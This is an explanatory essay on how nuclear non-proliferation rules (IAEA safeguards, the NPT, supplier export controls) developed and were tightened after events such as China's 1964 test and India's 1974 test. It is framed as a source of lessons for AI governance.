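# How the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons were tightened after warning events, and what this suggests for AI

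## How the spread of nuclear weapons is controlled

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. Governments pursue it through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, through limits on nuclear exports, and through inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA began work in Vienna in 1957. It both promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not use civil material for bombs, and these two jobs are somewhat in tension.

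The first rules were weak, and governments tightened them over several decades, often after an event exposed a gap, such as India's test of a nuclear device in 1974 or the discovery in 1991 of Iraq's secret weapons programme. To understand these cases, readers need to know what goes into a bomb, how inspectors track it, what states have promised one another and who decides that a state has broken its promise.

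### Fissile material is the bottleneck

A nuclear explosion needs atoms whose nuclei split when a slow neutron hits them. Each split releases energy and one or more fast neutrons, which can split more nuclei, and under the right conditions the chain reaction sustains itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* identifies uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the two most important isotopes. In discussions of proliferation, "fissile material" usually means highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the forms of these isotopes that can be used in a bomb.

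Many industrial states could make the other parts of a simple bomb, such as conventional explosives and electronics. Fissile material is much harder to obtain, because neither highly enriched uranium nor plutonium can be mined, and producing either one takes large, specialised plants. There are two industrial ways to make it.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically alike and differ in mass by little more than 1%, so most modern plants separate them by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. One centrifuge separates them only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands, each feeding slightly richer gas to the next.

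Civil enrichment plants worry people because making reactor fuel involves most of the sorting that a bomb needs, and the same machines can do the rest. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the heavier atoms leaves 7 in 175, or 4%, which is ordinary power-reactor fuel. Removing another 140 leaves 7 in 35, or 20%, the level at which the IAEA starts to call uranium highly enriched. Removing only 27 more leaves 7 in 8, which is close to 90% and suitable for a bomb. This calculation is simplified, because real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste stream, but the proportions are about right.

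Reprocessing is how states can obtain plutonium for weapons. Inside any uranium-fuelled reactor, some uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel. A reprocessing plant dissolves that fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. The American bomb programme developed the technique during the Second World War and used it to obtain plutonium for the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) recounts that civil use came later, when people wrongly feared that the world would run short of cheap uranium.

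So a state with civil plants of this kind legally has part of what it needs to make a bomb. How large a part depends on the material it holds. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, estimates how long a state would take to turn various materials into the metal components of a bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take 7 to 10 days, pure compounds such as plutonium oxide one to three weeks, plutonium still inside spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume that the state has already built every plant it needs and tested all the non-nuclear parts.

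### How inspectors count it

Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras, sampling and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In a 2002 booklet for governments, the IAEA called them an early warning mechanism and said that they do not prevent a state from acquiring nuclear material or technology. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

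Underneath the cameras and seals is bookkeeping. The plant's operator records what was there at the start of a period, what came in, what went out and what is there at the end, and inspectors check the figures with measurements of their own. The gap between what the books predict and what the operator finds is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

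Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg in spent fuel, ships out 785 kg and finds 59 kg in its closing inventory. According to its records, it should have 50 + 800 − 785 = 65 kg, so 6 kg is missing.

Inspectors judge that gap against the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Six kilograms is below the plutonium figure but close enough to be a concern.

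A gap between the recorded and measured amounts of plutonium can appear even when none has been taken, because plutonium clings to pipes and filters and every measurement carries some error. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects this gap to have a standard deviation of 1%, which on 800 kg comes to 8 kg, a whole significant quantity. If inspectors raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds two standard deviations, here 16 kg, they would detect the removal of 8 kg only about one time in six. Reactors are far easier to check because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, so the expected gap is zero. At plants that handle powders and liquids in bulk, the IAEA has to rely on cameras, seals and more frequent comparisons of records with measurements.

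Critics also dispute the IAEA's "significant quantity" itself. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that it is not the minimum needed for a bomb and points out that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* restates a case for cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would put plutonium at 1 kg. It also gives an example that counts against the IAEA's looser threshold for uranium enriched below 20%, which is set at 75 kg of uranium-235 because such material needs more enrichment before anyone can use it in a bomb. A stock of 375 kg of uranium at about 20% contains that much uranium-235, and further enrichment would recover nearly all of it, enough for three significant quantities of highly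 enriched uranium.

Moore says the significant quantities have not been lowered because of money. Halving the figure for plutonium would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the IAEA is chronically short of funds, so member states treat any change as a political matter. The significant quantity is best understood as a target for planning inspections that reflects budgets as well as physics.

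### What the count leaves out

All four terms in the equation come from a plant that the state has declared. If the state secretly builds a second enrichment plant, the IAEA has no accounts for it and no inspectors there, and the accounts of every declared plant can still balance exactly. A declared plant can also be misused. The IAEA gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a reactor under safeguards, leaves it there long enough to form plutonium and removes it without recording any of it.

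Inspectors have to establish that a state's declaration is both correct (what the state reported is accurate) and complete (the state reported everything). Material accountancy is a good way to check correctness, but it is nearly useless for checking completeness.

This gap is more in inspectors' means than in the law. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type for states without nuclear weapons, applies to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. Iraq had such an agreement in force throughout its secret programme. After 1991 governments wrote a voluntary supplement, the Additional Protocol, to give inspectors more information. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* explains that a state must apply both agreements before the IAEA can reach its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material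 in the country remains in peaceful use. In its findings for 2024, which Energy Jobline (2025) reprinted, the agency had not reached this conclusion for 92 states and could vouch only for their declared material. Its evaluation was still going on for 61 of them, and the other 31 had no Additional Protocol in force.

### What states promised one another

The obligation to accept these inspections comes from the NPT, a treaty of eleven articles. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition, and every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

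Five articles set out the bargain between the two groups. In Article I, the five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them. In Article II, the others promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires the others to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, and requires every party to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to them only if safeguards will cover the nuclear material involved. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

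The non-nuclear-weapon states' side of that exchange is firmer. Inspectors can check compliance with Articles II and III, but Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only at civil plants they choose to offer. Article III covers only peaceful activities, so a non-nuclear-weapon state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor.

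Article IV causes the most trouble. It does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and nothing elsewhere in the treaty forbids a state to build enrichment or reprocessing plants under safeguards. The text alone therefore appears to let a state stay within the rules while it develops everything it would need to build a bomb quickly. Iran's programme raised the question of whether a state may do this in 2003, and Larrimore, a retired IAEA official, finds it just as pressing two decades later in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*.

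Under Article X, a party may withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are, but it does not need their agreement. By the IAEA's conversion times, a state that had already separated its plutonium and prepared the other parts could turn plutonium oxide into bomb components well before its notice ran out. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026 (*Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026) and that calls to reconsider membership were growing in November (*Iran's NPT exit debate*, 2026).

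Most of the world's states, 191 by the IAEA's count, had safeguards agreements in force by mid-2025. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials.

### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member governments. The Board, not the inspectors, decides whether a breach has occurred. If it finds one, it reports the matter to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* notes that in theory this process is automatic, since the statute uses "shall" at every step. In practice, the governments on the Board are represented by diplomats who act on their instructions, and a finding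 of non-compliance has to win a vote.

A finding of non-compliance can come long before a report to the Security Council. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the last three steps of the procedure can happen one after another or all at once. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. This was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), and it concerned Iran's failure to cooperate over uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites. The Board voted 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026), with Russia, China and Niger against (The Express Tribune, 2026).

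The Board can do little beyond withdrawing the agency's assistance and a member's privileges. Heavier penalties, such as binding sanctions, are up to the Security Council, which the statute describes as "bearing the main responsibility" for international peace and security (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016). The Council may act on a report or ignore it. The five nuclear-weapon states, including Russia and China, are its permanent members, and each can veto a resolution.

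### What counts as a warning, and as a tightening

A warning event is one that shows governments a gap in the rules, whether or not it hurts anyone. A reactor accident can kill people without revealing whether any state is hiding a weapons programme. A few specks of uranium on an inspector's cotton swab harm nobody, but they can show that a state has been processing material it never declared. Such evidence is easier to dispute because the public cannot see it, the accused state will offer an innocent explanation, and friendly states on the Board may accept that explanation.

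Governments can tighten the rules in five ways after a warning event. They can bind more states, for instance by persuading a holdout to join the NPT. They can extend the rules to more items, for instance by requiring a licence for a machine that was once sold freely. They can give inspectors access to more places or at shorter notice. They can restrict exports further, which only the sellers need to agree to. Or they can penalise breaches more severely, through sanctions or by cutting off nuclear supplies.

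One of these can improve without the others improving. A protocol that gives inspectors more access does so only in the states that sign it, and even very thorough inspection achieves little if the Security Council will not act on what inspectors find. An account of any case therefore needs to specify which rules got stricter, for which states, how long the change took and whether it lasted. Some participants in debates on AI governance argue that weak first rules are acceptable because warnings will strengthen them later, and the nuclear record is one of the few long enough to test that idea.

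## The first weak rules, China's 1964 test and the 1968 treaty

The first serious proposal for controlling nuclear technology was stricter than anything governments have adopted since. In January 1946, five months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a US government committee under senior State Department official Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might prevent atomic energy from being used in war. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, which also included three industrial executives and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The government published their proposal that March, and it became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

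### A plan for international ownership

The consultants set out to design an inspection system but came to believe that inspection alone would fail. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) pointed out that civil and military nuclear work overlap so much that a ban on bombs would rest on each nation's good faith, and the mere suspicion that one nation was cheating would give its rivals a reason to cheat too. They also doubted that enough able inspectors could be found. By one estimate, a single plant using gaseous diffusion, the main enrichment technology of the day, would need 300 inspectors, and they thought few able people would want a career of auditing foreigners and looking for lies.

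The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed giving the dangerous work to an international authority instead of states. The authority would control uranium supplies and run the plants that make fissile material, while governments and companies could carry on with safer activities under licence (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). This would make inspection much simpler. If no state may legally own an enrichment plant, nobody has to prove what a secret one is for, because its existence is already a breach. Other governments would then have an early and unambiguous signal, and some time to act on it.

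Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He kept the international authority and added sanctions, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, against any state that made a bomb or interfered with the authority's plants. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet Union's response. He wanted a convention that would ban atomic weapons, require states to destroy existing ones within three months, and leave arrangements for control until later. He also refused to give up the veto.

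Much of the disagreement was over who would give something up first. Under the American plan, other countries would open their mines and plants to the authority while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage that it never defined. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, finds that American planners put a lot of effort into making control effective and very little into whether Moscow could accept it. They also thought they had time. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, and it tested one in 1949.

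Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission still approved a report based largely on the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Security Council could not agree, and the talks lapsed in 1949. Wu suggests there was some room to bargain. In 1947, for instance, the Soviet Union offered to let the control body make some decisions by majority vote, and the Americans did not explore how far the offer went. More flexible diplomacy might still have achieved nothing. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear policy, notes in Asterisk magazine that Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

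Hiroshima therefore counts against the view that visible harm produces strong rules. Governments had seen what the weapon did to a city and broadly agreed that it needed international control, but they lacked a sequence of steps that left neither side exposed while the other caught up. According to *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001), states eventually settled for inspecting national programmes because they thought an imperfect system was better than none, although analysts in the 1940s had emphatically rejected that approach.

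### Reactors arrive before inspectors

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that countries share the civil benefits of nuclear energy and create an international agency to oversee it. Until then the United States had kept the technology secret and made no effort to sell it. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) describes how Washington then declassified information and exports gradually began. The agency, the IAEA, was founded in 1957 but had no detailed inspection rules until 1961.

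In those years a supplier that wanted checks on its exports had to negotiate them with each buyer, and buyers saw the checks as a drawback. In 1957 France told Canada it would accept controls on Canadian uranium if it cost less than uranium sold without them. Canada refused and lost the sale. Western suppliers spent years trying to agree on common conditions so that none could win business by setting weaker ones.

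In the meantime, for example, Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor. It was called CIRUS, from "Canada-India Reactor" and "US", because the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors would check. Stewart notes that this was partly because the agreement came before the IAEA existed.

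CIRUS was small compared with a power station's reactor, but it could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. It ran on natural uranium at a thermal power of up to 40 megawatts, and a reactor of this kind makes a little under 1 gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. In a year with 250 days at full power, it would produce 40 × 250 = 10,000 megawatt-days of heat and roughly 9 kg of plutonium. The IAEA now treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. India later used plutonium from CIRUS in its 1974 test.

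The IAEA's first safeguards document, INFCIRC/26 of 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal power below 100 megawatts. CIRUS was well within that limit, but the rules applied only where a supplier and a buyer asked the agency to apply them. Many governments had misgivings even about these limited rules. India argued that safeguards discriminated against countries that had to import their technology, and the Soviet Union also opposed them until about 1963. The Kennedy administration debated whether to force its customers to accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones, and decided that in general it should persuade them instead.

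The IAEA's members extended the safeguards rules to larger reactors in 1964, adopted a revised system called INFCIRC/66 in 1965, and extended that system to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel fabrication in 1968. The safeguards applied item by item, covering a particular reactor or shipment and the material that came out of it, but not the rest of the country. A state could therefore buy one reactor under safeguards and build a similar one next door without inspection.

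These changes did tighten the rules, but they came from trade rather than from any particular warning event. India's search for a power reactor in the early 1960s prompted the United States to call the first meeting of Western suppliers, where France insisted on deciding each export case by case. Officials then regarded IAEA safeguards as a temporary measure until the great powers agreed on disarmament, and few expected the safeguards to become the basis of a worldwide system.

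### Kennedy's forecast and the Cuban missile crisis

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. His forecast drew on a secret study by Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense. According to Asterisk, McNamara listed eight states that might get the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought that many more could follow if the cost fell by 50 to 80 percent. Four states already had the bomb, so the list implied about twelve nuclear powers by 1973, fewer than even Kennedy's lower figure. Only China and, secretly, Israel had actually got the bomb by then.

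The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles on the island, had pushed both governments to manage their rivalry. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and in 1963 they agreed with Britain to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. The crisis also led Latin American governments to sign a treaty in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region.

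It is harder to credit the Cuban missile crisis with the NPT. Ireland had sponsored UN resolutions for such a treaty since the 1950s, and the General Assembly passed one unanimously in 1961. The State Department's official history of the negotiations, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, dates the first American-Soviet talks on the treaty to March 1962, seven months before the crisis. Kennedy did approve a new diplomatic effort late that year, and the crisis may have encouraged him, but the effort then stalled over West Germany.

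### The German question

Both superpowers worried about a West German bomb, but they had opposite ideas about how to prevent one. American officials wanted to give the Germans a share in a multilateral force, in which NATO allies would jointly own and crew ships that carried nuclear missiles while Washington kept a veto over firing them. Kennedy told Gromyko that one purpose of the force was to make it harder for the Germans to press for weapons of their own. A Soviet diplomat warned that the force would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease". The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* reports both remarks.

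Nobody had found a West German nuclear weapons programme. In June 1963, American intelligence analysts reported no sign of plans for one, although West Germany's growing civil nuclear industry would make one feasible. Fear of a German bomb came more from memories of the Second World War and doubt about whether later chancellors would keep Konrad Adenauer's 1954 promise not to make one.

Washington gave the force priority for several years. In April 1964, President Lyndon Johnson decided to try to conclude talks on it by the end of the year. The Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that allowed the force, and West Germany would not promise to do without nuclear weapons until the force existed. West Germany also insisted that China join the treaty, which China had already refused to do.

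### China's test

American officials knew months ahead that a Chinese test was coming. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which wanted a treaty more than the rest of the government did, used the expected test to argue for one. In August 1964 it warned that a test would push other states towards the bomb and that the United States might soon face ten nuclear powers, and later twenty. It proposed dropping the demand that China join the treaty. It also wanted the main suppliers to export only to countries with adequate safeguards and to keep centrifuge technology from spreading. Exporters took up these measures only after India's test ten years later.

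The agency did not prevail that time. According to the State Department history, diplomats refused to offer Moscow assurances about the multilateral force, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the timing was wrong because talks on the force were at a critical stage.

China exploded a nuclear device on 16 October 1964. The test broke no rule, because no treaty applied to China, but it exposed a political problem. A poor country outside both superpowers' control had built the bomb, which gave its neighbours, above all India and Japan, a reason to consider doing the same.

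The US government's first reaction to the test was mixed. Johnson publicly promised to continue the effort against proliferation and to support states without the bomb if they were threatened with nuclear blackmail. In private, however, the test had made his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, more open to looser rules. At a meeting on 23 November, Rusk asked whether the United States should keep opposing the spread of nuclear weapons, and suggested that it might be desirable in some situations for Japan and India to have their own. McNamara doubted that either would ever have a suitable deterrent. The meeting kept the existing policy, and Rusk agreed to it.

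Johnson also asked a group of outsiders under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, to study the problem. In January 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, usually called the Gilpatric Committee, told him that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". Its members had started with different opinions but reached a unanimous view. They rejected letting India or Japan build nuclear weapons to balance China, because they expected Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to follow, and then probably West Germany and other European countries.

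They recommended a treaty, strong pressure on states that hesitated to sign it, and a bigger budget and wider duties for the IAEA. They said work on the treaty should not wait for a decision on a NATO nuclear force. They also wanted economic penalties that the president could impose quickly on any state that decided to build a bomb.

These proposals had a looser link to the NPT than Arms Control Wonk (2009), a specialist blog, suggests when it says they led to the treaty. Johnson disliked the report and barred its circulation beyond his cabinet, as Sueiro Bal recounts, and the treaty still took more than three years. The committee gave officials who already wanted a treaty an agreed case for one, but it did not remove the German obstacle.

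### Finding words both sides could sign

The United States presented a draft treaty in August 1965 at an eighteen-nation disarmament conference in Geneva, and the Soviet Union presented a rival draft in September at the UN General Assembly in New York. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, suggests that the multilateral force was becoming a non-issue by that August, but the Soviets apparently disagreed. In September 1966 Gromyko was still asking Rusk whether the plan was alive, and the next month an American diplomat told the Soviet embassy that a "public funeral" for nuclear sharing would do too much political damage.

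The two sides got past this with simpler wording that did not mention alliances. In September 1966 their negotiating teams had drafted language saying that no transfer could go through an alliance, but Washington rejected it because it seemed to treat NATO as if it did not exist. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, had meanwhile suggested that the treaty simply forbid transfers without naming any recipient, and the American side then offered the words "to any recipient whatsoever". The Soviet side adopted that phrase in November, although it still wanted words about alliances, and it is now in Article I.

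The finished treaty prohibits a jointly owned NATO nuclear force, but it does not cover American weapons stored in West Germany under American guard, or allies planning together for nuclear war. The United States told its allies that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. West Germany could accept this more easily once it had a say in NATO's planning group.

The documents suggest that the German question shaped the treaty more than China did. It gave the Soviet Union its main reason to want a treaty, and it explains most of the delay between 1962 and late 1966. China's test did not change the Soviet position. When Rusk met Gromyko a few weeks later, Gromyko was still violently opposed to the multilateral force. The two sides agreed two years after the test, once the Americans were willing to give up joint ownership of warheads.

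Both superpowers also wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small, whichever country might be next, and without that shared interest neither fear would have led to a treaty. China's test probably made American officials work faster and think more about India, but it is hard to show that it did more. Even when Rusk let the talks resume in November 1966, he warned that "this whole operation has to be renounceable by us if need be".

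The NonPro Archive's *Intelligence Memorandum* (1967), an American document from February of that year, reports reservations in West Germany, Italy, Japan and India about security and about the draft treaty's effect on their scientific progress. The National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American briefing paper from that April, attributes West Germany's difficulties with the treaty to a reluctance to give up nuclear weapons permanently while the Soviet Union still blocked German reunification. The United States included several West German suggestions in the draft, and President Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written it.

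Inspection was the last large problem. West Germany, Italy, France and the three Benelux countries already inspected one another through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and saw no need for IAEA inspections. The Soviet Union did not trust a body whose members all belonged to NATO. When the superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967, they left the safeguards article blank. In January 1968 they added text that let states make agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, so Euratom could keep its inspectors and the IAEA could verify their work.

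The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 with 95 votes in favour, and more than 50 states signed it on 1 July. Before the signing, a State Department analyst had warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then use the withdrawal clause to leave.

### Inspection at strategic points

The NPT required inspection but did not specify how inspectors would work. A committee open to all IAEA members began meeting in June 1970 to write a model agreement, and the IAEA's Board of Governors approved it in April 1971. The corrected version of 1972, INFCIRC/153, is still the standard text.

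The countries where inspectors would have the most to inspect had the most influence over the inspection rules. West Germany and Japan had signed the NPT but not ratified it, and the treaty would be worth much less without them. Both were building large nuclear industries and hoped to export. They feared that inspectors from competing countries would learn commercial secrets, and that they would bear the cost and interruptions of inspection while plants in the nuclear-weapon states ran without it. Johnson had tried to address this unequal treatment in December 1967 by offering to open American civil plants to IAEA inspection. Japan also wanted terms as good as Euratom's.

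West German researchers at Karlsruhe had worked out how inspectors could check a plant without roaming through it. They could measure the material as it passed a few well-chosen places, such as the point where spent fuel enters a reprocessing line or where the product leaves it. The NPT's preamble had already endorsed this idea, and INFCIRC/153 limited routine inspections to the records and the "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state have agreed on for each plant.

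The text also caps how much inspecting the agency may do. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling depends on E, the larger of its stock and its yearly throughput in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium are ordinary kilograms:

maximum inspector-days per year = 30 × √E

A reprocessing plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year may therefore receive at most 30 × √800, or about 850, inspector-days a year. The agreement counts 300 days as one inspector-year, so this is fewer than three full-time inspectors. Because of the square root, doubling a plant's throughput raises the limit by only about 40%. For plants of this type, the limit is never less than one and a half inspector-years, however small the plant. Lilienthal's consultants had expected a single enrichment plant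 to need 300 inspectors, and they did not think even that would be enough.

The agreement covered all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whereas INFCIRC/66 had covered only particular items. But it loosened the rules on inspectors' access. The IAEA's 1956 statute had promised them access "at all times to all places and data" that their work required, and routine inspections now allowed much less. Ozga describes how the negotiators protected commercial interests, restricted the agency's activities and kept knowledge from it.

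The negotiators left some stronger powers in the text. The IAEA has both the right and the duty to make sure that safeguards also cover undeclared material. If the information it receives is inadequate, it may ask for a special inspection at additional places. The state has to agree to the extra access, but in urgent cases the Board can require it to cooperate without waiting for arbitration, and can report a refusal to the Security Council.

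The agency did not demand a special inspection of an undeclared place until 1993. To ask for one, it needed a reason to suspect a particular building, but its inspectors spent their time at strategic points in plants that the state had chosen to show them. The agency had no satellites of its own, and member governments did not routinely give it intelligence. Officials came to treat checking declared material as their whole job, and they continued to do so until the discoveries in Iraq in 1991.

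### Who stayed outside

The NPT entered into force in March 1970 without many of the states it was meant to restrain. France and China, which already had the bomb, did not join until 1992. West Germany and Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976, so the treaty did not bind three of the most capable industrial states for its first five years.

Several others refused to sign. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty and wanted to keep the right to make "peaceful" nuclear explosives. Argentina and Chile would not sign unless Brazil did. Argentina and Chile eventually joined in 1995, and Brazil in 1998. South Africa did not join until 1991. Israel voted for the treaty at the United Nations but never signed it.

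India, the state that American officials had worried about most after China's test, also refused to sign. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi believed that India had to keep the option of nuclear weapons, with China and Pakistan on its borders, and Pakistan would not sign unless India did. By then India had been running the CIRUS reactor for years, and it had its own plant at Trombay that could separate the reactor's plutonium. No inspector had access to either.

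## India 1974: exporters agree on common limits

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. It had separated the plutonium at Trombay from the spent fuel of CIRUS, a reactor Canada had supplied. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water, which slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. This let CIRUS run on natural uranium, so India could make plutonium without an enrichment plant.

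India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a phrase that sounded less strange then than it does now. The United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and mining, and the NPT promised states without the bomb a share in any benefits. India's agreements with Canada and the United States allowed only peaceful uses, but the three governments had not agreed on what "peaceful" meant. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) show that American officials foresaw the problem. In October 1970 they told India that nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, and that a test would be incompatible with its agreements with the United States. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India. In February 1972 State Department analysts predicted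 that India would probably claim anyway that a "peaceful" device was consistent with the agreements.

India was outside the NPT and CIRUS had no inspectors, so those agreements were the only restraint on how India used the plutonium, and the suppliers had left India to interpret them. A month after the test, Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

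### What American intelligence missed

The test surprised Washington, although American agencies had received several leads. Early in 1972, several secret reports said that India was about to test. State Department analysts warned that India could probably hide its preparations, because the United States gave the subject only a "relatively modest priority". In June, Ryohei Murata, a Japanese diplomat, told the State Department that India had decided to test and named the Thar Desert as the site. Indian scientists had begun building the components for the test only weeks earlier. American officials discounted the tip because it was not the official view of Japan's foreign ministry.

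In August 1972 a joint intelligence estimate put the chance that India had already decided to test at "roughly even". Indira Gandhi probably approved the final preparations the following month. From October, American analysts wrote less about the Indian programme. In 1973 John Pinajian, the US Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India, grew suspicious when India's main nuclear research centre kept him out, even though the Indian authorities had approved his experiment there. The American consul in Bombay reported this to Washington, but little came of it. Four months before the test, the embassy in New Delhi judged an early test less likely than in previous years because India was short of money.

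The intelligence agencies' review, finished in July 1974, concluded that the evidence in 1972 had justified odds of 60 to 40 in favour of a decision to test. The reviewers found that analysts had assumed somebody else was responsible for finding hard evidence, and that nobody had asked the photographic interpreters to study satellite pictures the agencies had specifically requested. The reviewers saw no "sense of urgency" and suspected that this reflected the attitudes of policymakers. An interagency study of how to discourage a test had been on Kissinger's desk since September 1972.

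Better intelligence might not have prevented the test. The embassy thought outside pressure would have no effect on India, and the interagency study warned that a highly visible American effort could speed up a decision. The test did more to change the rules for exporters than to help the United States anticipate the next programme. The reviewers recommended giving proliferation a much higher priority in future, but a follow-up in October 1976 found that their recommendations had had little impact.

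### A plan that was older than the test

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* traces the group's first meetings to India's 1974 nuclear test, but the proposal for such talks is slightly older. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon tightened American policy on exporting highly enriched uranium and asked for a plan to bring in other exporters. Officials from several agencies delivered the plan on 25 March 1974, eight weeks before the test, in the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974).

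They recommended talks with other suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. They reasoned that American limits on uranium exports would matter little if many countries soon had plutonium or could enrich uranium themselves. They also had a commercial motive. The United States already applied most of the limits it would be proposing, so common rules would add few new limits on its exports and might save some sales by "equalizing terms among suppliers".

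Exporters already had a forum, but it was too narrow. Since 1971 a group of NPT members and prospective members had met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to work out which equipment the treaty's export clause covered. The Zangger Committee, as the group was known, drew up the first trigger list. Its members would sell the listed items only if the buyer promised not to use them for explosives, accepted IAEA safeguards on them and imposed the same conditions on anyone it resold them to. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, notes that members agreed on the list by 1972 but did not publish it until August 1974 because of Soviet delays. The list covered equipment and materials but not technical know-how. France, a major exporter, stayed out because it rejected the NPT.

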